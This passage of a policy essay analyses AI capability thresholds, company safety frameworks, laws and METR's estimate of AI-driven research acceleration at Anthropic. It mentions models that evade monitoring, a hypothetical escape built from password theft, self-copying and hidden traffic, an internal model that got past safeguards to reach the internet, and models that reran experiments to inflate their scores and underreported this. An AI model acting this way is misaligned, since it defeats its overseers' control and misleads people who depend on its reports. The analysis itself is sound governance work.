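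Suppose the developer considers all three rates equally likely. The average chance of an attempt is then 3.7% a year, so an attempt's chance of success can be at most 2.7% if the risk is to stay within the tolerated level. Averaging the three limits instead would give 37%, which carries nearly 14 times the tolerated risk. The highest rate accounts for most of the average chance of an attempt, so a developer that is unsure about its system's inclinations has to set the threshold almost as low as it would for a badly behaved system.

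Companies usually define their thresholds for a system without safeguards, which in the example means *m* = 1 and a limit of 1%. The developer must have its safeguards in place by the time the system reaches a 1% chance of success, and those safeguards are no longer enough once the chance reaches 10%. If the developer improved them until they missed 1 attempt in 100, the 10% limit would rise to 100%.

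The tolerated risk also has to cover everything else that could go wrong. A developer that splits its 1 in 10,000 equally among five separate routes can allow only a 2% chance of success on this one. Ten developers that each accept 1 in 10,000 together impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000 on everyone else. Because risks add up across developers, there is good reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the tolerated risk. Whoever sets it has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

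Koessler and colleagues want the result to inform a capability threshold but not determine it. That seems right, because a tenfold error in one guess moves the limit from 10% to 1%. Even a rough calculation is useful, though, because a company that has written down its limit will find it harder to argue for a higher one after seeing the test results.

### The wording now in force

Anthropic ties its threshold for automated AI R&D to a twofold acceleration of AI progress. Four other large developers set out their thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The *Preparedness Framework*, the oldest of these, is still in force. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it also published its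 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements. In August, OpenAI applied the *Preparedness Framework* when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

| Company | Automated AI R&D | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High:* helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. *Critical:* is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Three tiers, which run from simple deception on request to stealth that monitoring cannot reliably detect |
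| Google DeepMind | *Acceleration:* has sped up AI progress substantially from historical rates. *Automation:* can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out that it significantly undermines human control |
| Meta | Does research typical of a senior research engineer, or speeds up AI progress substantially from historical rates | Recognises tests or monitoring and consistently evades or disables them |
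| xAI | None | None published |

OpenAI must meet a stricter security standard when a model reaches its High threshold for self-improvement, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. High works as an early warning, since OpenAI wants to make significant progress on safety research and security before a model comes near Critical.

OpenAI can confirm that the speed condition for Critical has been met only after months of faster progress. The condition requires several months at a pace that produces a new generation of models every four weeks, and OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model. If "several" means three, the company will have done 15 months' work at the 2024 pace by the time it is sure that a model has reached the threshold. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, should be detectable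 earlier, but only if people can recognise one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on a web forum, objects that AI systems already surpass humans at some narrow tasks and that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing these systems from a superhuman research scientist. It adds that OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology, cyber and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) when it released GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement.

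A model also reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level only after the company has used it and progress has sped up, so nobody can test a new model for that level in advance. Google DeepMind plans to draw on information about its own rate of progress. It says it can rely on that information here but not for weapons, because an outsider might work harder than the company's testers to get a dangerous ability out of a model, but is unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does.

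The automation level includes a price because a system that costs far more than the people it replaces adds little to the research workforce. Google DeepMind also recommends the framework's strictest security for this level. With enough computing power, someone who stole such a model could use it to quickly build much more powerful ones.

All these speed-ups depend on the choice of baseline. OpenAI compares with 2024, while Google DeepMind compares with "historical rates" and does not say which years count. If the comparison period moves forward, it will come to include years in which AI had already sped up the work, and a steady acceleration might never look substantial.

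Meta uses the same phrase but adds a test. It would consider progress substantially faster if models saturated new benchmarks (scored about as high as the tests allow) within six months of publication. This would have to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, and for at least two recent benchmarks in each. An advantage of this test is that outsiders could check it, but how quickly models saturate a benchmark also depends on how difficult its makers made it.

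### Thresholds for loss of control

The companies' thresholds for loss of control are less settled than those for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several relevant abilities, including a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help and to undermine its own safeguards, but only as subjects for research. OpenAI set no levels for these abilities because it could not yet measure them rigorously or lacked a mature threat model. The tiers in the table come from its newer document, where OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model in the middle tier does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers).

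Google DeepMind added its level for stealth in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), an announcement the company has since updated, explains the new type of level as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Once a model reaches the stealth level, the company periodically reassesses the risk that the model is misaligned, and adds safeguards to internal uses if it finds that risk unacceptable. The threshold applies as soon as the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of control, which puts the burden of proof on the company. But nobody can rule out everything, so the threshold's meaning depends on what evidence the company would accept. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the definition "notably vague" and asks which evaluations would decide the matter.

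Meta's researchers found that many routes to loss of control require defeating the same few control mechanisms, so Meta set its thresholds at the failure of two of them: people's ability to evaluate a system before deployment and their ability to monitor it afterwards. Meta therefore doesn't have to foresee every catastrophe that might follow. In the earlier example of an AI system that robs banks and bribes staff, Meta would need to know whether the system could hide the theft from the people monitoring it, but not what the money was for.

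Meta tests models in two stages. The first checks for modest abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours, or carrying out a hidden side task without spoiling the main one. Two hours is a low bar by the standards of late 2026, and this stage is meant to select models for harder, more realistic tests. If those tests show that a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, it needs safeguards before Meta releases it, and in the worst cases before Meta develops it further.

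Meta measures a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. One illustrative requirement is a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI used the same test and promised to keep dishonest answers below half. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch blog post about an earlier version with the same limit, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This criticism is a little too strong, since a system that lies readily is harder to oversee. But neither company explains its choice of cut-off or connects it to a probability of losing control.

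The June 2026 version of xAI's framework contains no such figure. xAI writes that it reviews "risk tiers" before accepting a risk, but does not list them. The framework also has no threshold for automated AI R&D. A reader cannot tell what result would lead the company to hold back a model.

The four frameworks do little to address the slow pathways. OpenAI tracks a risk only if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses the same criterion and acknowledges that the criterion can exclude catastrophic harms that unfold gradually. Meta describes one slow pathway, in which people depend on AI for supervision until they lose the skill to do it themselves, but lists it as a subject for further research and sets no threshold for it.

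### Which companies show their working

None of the four publishes a derivation like the one in the worked example. Google DeepMind's method comes closest. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical level as "the minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to follow one. This works back through a causal chain, but the framework contains no tolerated probability and no estimate for any link. In the review, the Centre's staff member asks Google DeepMind to justify its chosen levels better.

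OpenAI lists the harm it fears beside each threshold, so readers can follow its reasoning, though not its calculations. In its newer document, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, but it gives neither estimate. xAI describes the same exercise and also leaves out the results. Meta publishes outcomes, short scenarios and examples of the abilities each scenario needs, but withholds the detailed steps for security reasons. Security is a fair reason to withhold the steps of a biological attack, but it hardly applies to the probability of harm a company will tolerate, because knowing that number would not help anyone carry out an attack.

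OpenAI's two documents provide a rare chance to check whether the thresholds are based on the size of the harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that based its thresholds on the size of the harm would probably set lower ones for the smaller harm, since a weaker system could cause it.

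Yet OpenAI describes the two upper tiers for biological weapons, and the top tier for cyberattacks, in almost exactly the same words as the older document. Both harms may require the same abilities, but if so, the size of the harm did not affect where OpenAI set the level.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar problems across twelve companies. It scored them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would still score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. The assessment first appeared in December 2025, so it probably does not cover the 2026 revisions, but those do not state what probability of loss of control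 would be tolerated either.

The immaturity of the science is part of the explanation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on proposed US federal rules, states that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. A company could still publish the risk it tolerates and its best guess for each link, with wide margins of error, as the developer in the invented example did.

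### Thresholds in law

Legislators have set thresholds for both the size of the harm and the amount of computing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act, as quoted by xAI, requires the incident to involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

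The Act specifies how severe the harm must be, which is half of a risk threshold, but it gives no probability beyond "foreseeable and material", so each company still has to choose its own *T*. Because the harm must come from a "single incident", the Act also excludes gradual disempowerment, however much harm it does in total.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a regulator can easily show that a company broke a numerical limit but would struggle to show that it misjudged what was "acceptable".

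The European Union's AI Act relies on a Code of Practice for the details. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Loss of control is among the risks that signatories must assess and reduce. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code's definition, unlike several others, does not require the loss to be irreversible, so it can cover less extreme events. Signatories still write their own tiers, as OpenAI did.

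The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A first filter like this should catch the dangerous models even if it also flags harmless ones, because a closer look will clear the harmless models, but nobody will look again at the models the filter misses.

Such misses become more likely as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If algorithms became five times more efficient every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take 2 × 10²⁵ a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after that, which is below both thresholds.

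Legislators could lower the compute threshold regularly, though this would bring in many harmless models, or they could add a capability test. Meta's definition of frontier AI already uses both criteria, covering any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train or is likely to be more capable than existing models in one of Meta's risk areas. A regulator worried about automated R&D might instead count all the compute a company devotes to research, rather than the compute used to train one model.

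### Can anyone set a precise level?

Stix and colleagues decline to set a capability threshold for loss of control because they think researchers understand too little about how an AI system's capabilities and propensities contribute to it. They also leave aside how capabilities combine. The definitions they collected differ even on the rough level of capability required. Some writers expect loss of control only from systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

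Setting thresholds for combinations of capabilities is harder, because capabilities compound. Suppose an escape requires the system to steal a password, copy its own files and hide the traffic. If it has an independent 30% chance of succeeding at each step, it escapes 2.7% of the time, which is below the 10% limit from the worked example. If each chance rises to 50%, it escapes 12.5% of the time, which is above the limit. A company that tested each ability separately against a 60% threshold would miss this, because each would still be below it.

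A system that can try two independent routes, each with a 6% chance of success, has nearly a 12% chance of succeeding overall. An ability that helps a system succeed may also help it get past the safeguards. Suppose its chance of success is only 5%, well below the limit, but it hides so well that the safeguards now miss half of all attempts. The yearly risk is then 2.5 in 10,000, well over the tolerated level.

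OpenAI addresses some combinations of abilities. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to pursue long tasks unaided might bypass the company's monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. But a company can write rules only for combinations that somebody has thought of, and even ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers and governments act on what they can control now: where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what it may do without approval. Each system should get only the permissions its task requires. Such limits reduce the danger at any level of ability, and developers and governments can impose them without knowing how the abilities combine.

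A defender of thresholds can accept all this and still want a rough trigger. Tight permissions make a system slower and less useful, so companies will not impose them equally on every model and need some rule for when to begin. A company without a stated threshold still accepts some level of risk with each release, but it decides case by case, and outsiders cannot see what level it accepted. A trigger that is too low makes the company add safeguards it doesn't need, while one that is too high may delay them until the system has learned to evade them.

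A capability threshold can be less precise when crossing it has milder consequences. Meta can use a crude two-hour checkpoint because a model that passes it only undergoes more tests. OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt to development, so an undefined term such as "superhuman" leaves room for a damaging dispute just when the company is supposed to stop.

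## Measuring whether a capability threshold has been crossed

People can disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI R&D is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, outside evaluators estimated the pace at 1.9 times its former level, and Anthropic had said publicly in August that it was still less than double. A researcher at the evaluators' organisation concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

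### What Anthropic counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is for models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
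- It is plausible that the automation of research and engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. A doubling that came from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress at the old rate in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies "effective" computing by 9. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably speed up progress by much less, because researchers are only one of the inputs.

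The threshold is based on the threat of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic's research institute, describes how this could lead to loss of control. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, and if they built their successors, the misalignment could become more frequent and less well understood with each generation. Faster AI research could also bring forward the other dangers in the policy, such as help with biological weapons.

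A doubling in the rate of progress doesn't prove that this loop has become self-sustaining. The threshold in Tadepalli's model is whether each round of progress is enough to sustain the next. Progress could run at twice the old rate for years without meeting that condition, or meet it while still at 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic's definition also requires signs of further acceleration, but that part is a forecast and has no numerical threshold.

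The total pace of progress also has to rise. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate, and AI restores the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the slowdown and AI's contribution might keep cancelling out. The company concedes in the policy's list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

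Anthropic does not have to stop development if its models cross the threshold. The models would then count as "highly capable", and an outside reviewer would have to examine any risk report on them whose public version left out important information. Anthropic also plans to do ambitious security research and keep complete logs of its AI development. It promises to delay development in only two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

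### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Staff of METR, which tracks models' time horizons, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

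The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR offers for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the recent rise looks steeper than it was and 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's series the better guide.

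Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks need questions with clear answers, and many research questions don't have them.

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

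Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable when the danger is a race between developers, but the redactions leave readers with the benchmark trend and very little of the evidence about its cause. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an unredacted version might not have settled the matter.

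### "Not yet" in public, "plausible" in private

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which could also describe a figure such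 as 1.3.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold sits below the dangerous level, so a finding of low risk does not show whether the threshold has been crossed.

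In its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which was the main issue nine months later.

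Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use such filings to warn investors of what could happen, so "may" commits Anthropic to little. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, given METR's findings and Anthropic's own definition. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

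### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra also calculates, in three steps, that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers about ten times as fast.

She begins by treating capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in algorithms and design that get more out of the same computing. The assumption here is that training compute has gone on growing at its old rate, so the multipliers must supply all the extra speed. Suppose they used to supply a share *s* of progress, and overall progress is now *g* times as fast. They must then be growing *m* times as fast as before, where

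$$m = \frac{g - (1 - s)}{s}$$

In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithms contribute equally, so *s* is one half and a doubling requires *m* = 3. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, *m* would be 2.5. Cotra gives a likely range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

The second step goes from algorithms to people. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up discovery by the same factor. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power, and assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

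$$\text{research output} = \text{labour}^{1/2} \times \text{experiment compute}^{1/2}$$

If AI adds nothing to the supply of computing, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of two to three times therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. The equal weights on labour and computing are a guess, and the result depends heavily on them. For a threefold speed-up (*m* = 3), labour would have to rise about 5 times if it had a weight of two-thirds and 27 times if it had a weight of one-third.

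Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. When the pace of progress doubles, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, but the number of human researchers grows only as quickly as before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required speed-up is about ten times, though it could be substantially more or less. This adjustment assumes that AI has been driving the acceleration for some time. If other factors caused most of the acceleration in late 2025, as METR thinks, AI-driven progress has used up fewer easy ideas and the adjustment is smaller.

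The next table repeats the first two steps for other estimates of the overall pace, with *s* set to one half and all of the acceleration attributed to AI.

| Overall pace compared with before | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The first and last rows are the two ends of the range METR got from different analysis choices. The overall pace differs between them by a factor of less than three, but the implied researcher productivity differs by a factor of 16. The calculation shows that doubling progress is a much bigger change than doubling productivity, but the estimate of ten is only as reliable as the 1.9 used to calculate it.

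Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the speed-up from AI tools "serial labor acceleration". At an acceleration of four, a company would be indifferent between its present AI tools and having no AI but employees who could fit four hours' work, including thinking and meetings, into every hour. A tenfold acceleration would increase output more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people working side by side rarely get ten times as much done.

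Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report informally, a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The match is encouraging but only weakly confirms her figure. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, and their median estimate was about a fourfold increase in output. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Redwood Research thought a fourfold serial speed-up very unlikely. METR's earlier research also showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

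Kwa (2026) uses a different measurement, the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as fast, on standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Not all of his colleagues agree with him. His estimate is a lower bound, so it is consistent with Cotra's figure of ten, but equally with a figure of three.

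### A test that the models failed

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found in October 2026 that AI did not do well at research by itself, although one might expect it to if researchers are ten times as fast. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

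Epoch AI chose two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, whose training data did not include the paper. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. Each model had to think of an idea, implement it, run experiments and improve on the results.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and the figure was 15% when adjusted for time. Sol seems to have achieved this improvement by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

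Both write-ups gave a more favorable picture. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Rerunning can raise the best score even if the method hasn't improved, because scores vary by chance. The best of five runs of a useless method will, on average, score more than one standard deviation above the method's true level. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

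Newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with an unacknowledged partial copy of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully solved the task, so it was hard to carry out an idea as well as to come up with one.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI R&D, although they say progress has been exceptionally fast. Their result bears mainly on the first way to reach Anthropic's threshold, replacing all research staff. METR measured the second way, the acceleration of research. AI can speed people up greatly while they still supply the ideas, and an Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour.

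The two findings do put pressure on each other, though. If people must still do a share *h* of the original work at their old speed, and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which was first used for computers. If *h* is 20%, researchers can never become more than five times as fast, however good AI is at everything else. A tenfold speed-up requires *h* to be below 10%. If *h* is 5% and the rest of the work becomes 20 times as fast, the overall speed-up is just over tenfold. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would make Cotra's figure possible. But her figure is too high if inventing methods and checking AI's misleading reports take up a fifth of what was a researcher's working week before AI.

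Epoch AI's test covers one invention and two models, and the unreleased models in METR's data are more capable. Anthropic has published a more favourable case, in which its agents worked in April 2026 on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. AI seems to do best on tasks where someone else has already defined success, which are also the tasks that a benchmark index measures.

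The inflated write-ups are also a problem for measurement. Anthropic warns that once models reach the threshold, AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and it recommends very high standards of evidence if they do. If models exaggerate their results while helping to assess their own contribution, the speed-up will look larger than it is. A model with a reason to hide its abilities could make it look smaller.

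### Why the verdict can go either way

The published estimates differ more because of choices about what to compare, such as the baseline, than because of disagreement about the facts. METR's baseline ends in October 2025, but Anthropic's definition calls for a period without significant contributions from AI. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was already writing and running code for the company's engineers during 2025. The true acceleration is larger than 1.9 if AI had already sped up progress in the later part of the baseline, and smaller if Anthropic's early scores were too low.

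The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. He adds that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and no lasting change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum reader who reworked METR's chart, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope also fits the data quite well. If that account is right, part of the year's gain came from a one-time jump and will not repeat.

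Anthropic's example measures progress in multiples of effective compute, while AECI, an index, measures it in points. Doubling the points gained per year is a doubling in the policy's sense only if a point represents the same multiple everywhere on the scale.

Anthropic's definition requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's 80% easily meets that lenient standard. A stricter rule would count only the part of the acceleration that AI produced. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses METR's estimates to calculate an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone.

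| What is compared with the earlier pace | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private risk report (METR's calculation) | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones (METR) | 1.9 |
| The same without the newest internal models (Mowshowitz) | about 1.7 |
| Only the acceleration due to AI (Lifland and colleagues) | 1.7 |
| The slope after a one-off jump (dprkay) | 1.63 |
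| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4 |

None of these figures reaches two, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how much margin for error is allowed. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 represents a spread of belief around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. A company that wanted to be 95% sure before declaring a crossing would wait, while one that followed Google DeepMind's wording for stealth, and acted once it could not rule out the danger, would already have acted. Anthropic does not specify how confident it must be that the doubling has occurred.

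Two considerations favour Cotra's reading. First, the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, and the company's filing describes the crossing as possibly imminent. Second, 1.9 is an average over the whole period since October 2025. If the pace rose during that time, it is now above the average. For example, a steady climb from the old rate to 2.8 times the old rate would average 1.9.

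It seems reasonable to treat "roughly two" as crossing the threshold. Crossing it mainly brings more security work and outside review, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm. A single company's index could mislead, and the figure for all developers is well short of two. These would be strong reasons to wait if crossing the threshold forced Anthropic to stop.

### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

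METR's estimate changed forecasts immediately. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates for the *AI 2027* milestones into the 2030s, but on 10 November Lifland and colleagues wrote that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. An acceleration of 1.7 times put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a pace by November.

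Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the faster pace on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlines a law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a general pacing of AI progress, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limits, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

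Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic also took two steps by itself. It delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. It will also trial a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

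A waiting period sets a minimum time for each trip around the feedback loop, which rules out Ord's condition for runaway growth. A 60-day wait allows at most six trips a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. Progress within those limits might still be too fast for people to oversee.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The estimates are medians of wide distributions.

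| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The estimate for the longer waiting period is generous, since it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A regulator would also have to measure whether a model met that standard, and a company could release many small upgrades that each fell short of it.

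Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones. Amodei's idea is to block models that reach a capability threshold without comparable improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing that companies devote to AI research. Verifying the cap may be difficult, but inspectors would not have to decide whether a model just short of a capability threshold is close enough to count.

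Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the government to seek an international agreement. Under his plan, if China refused, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

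## Setting thresholds for economic displacement

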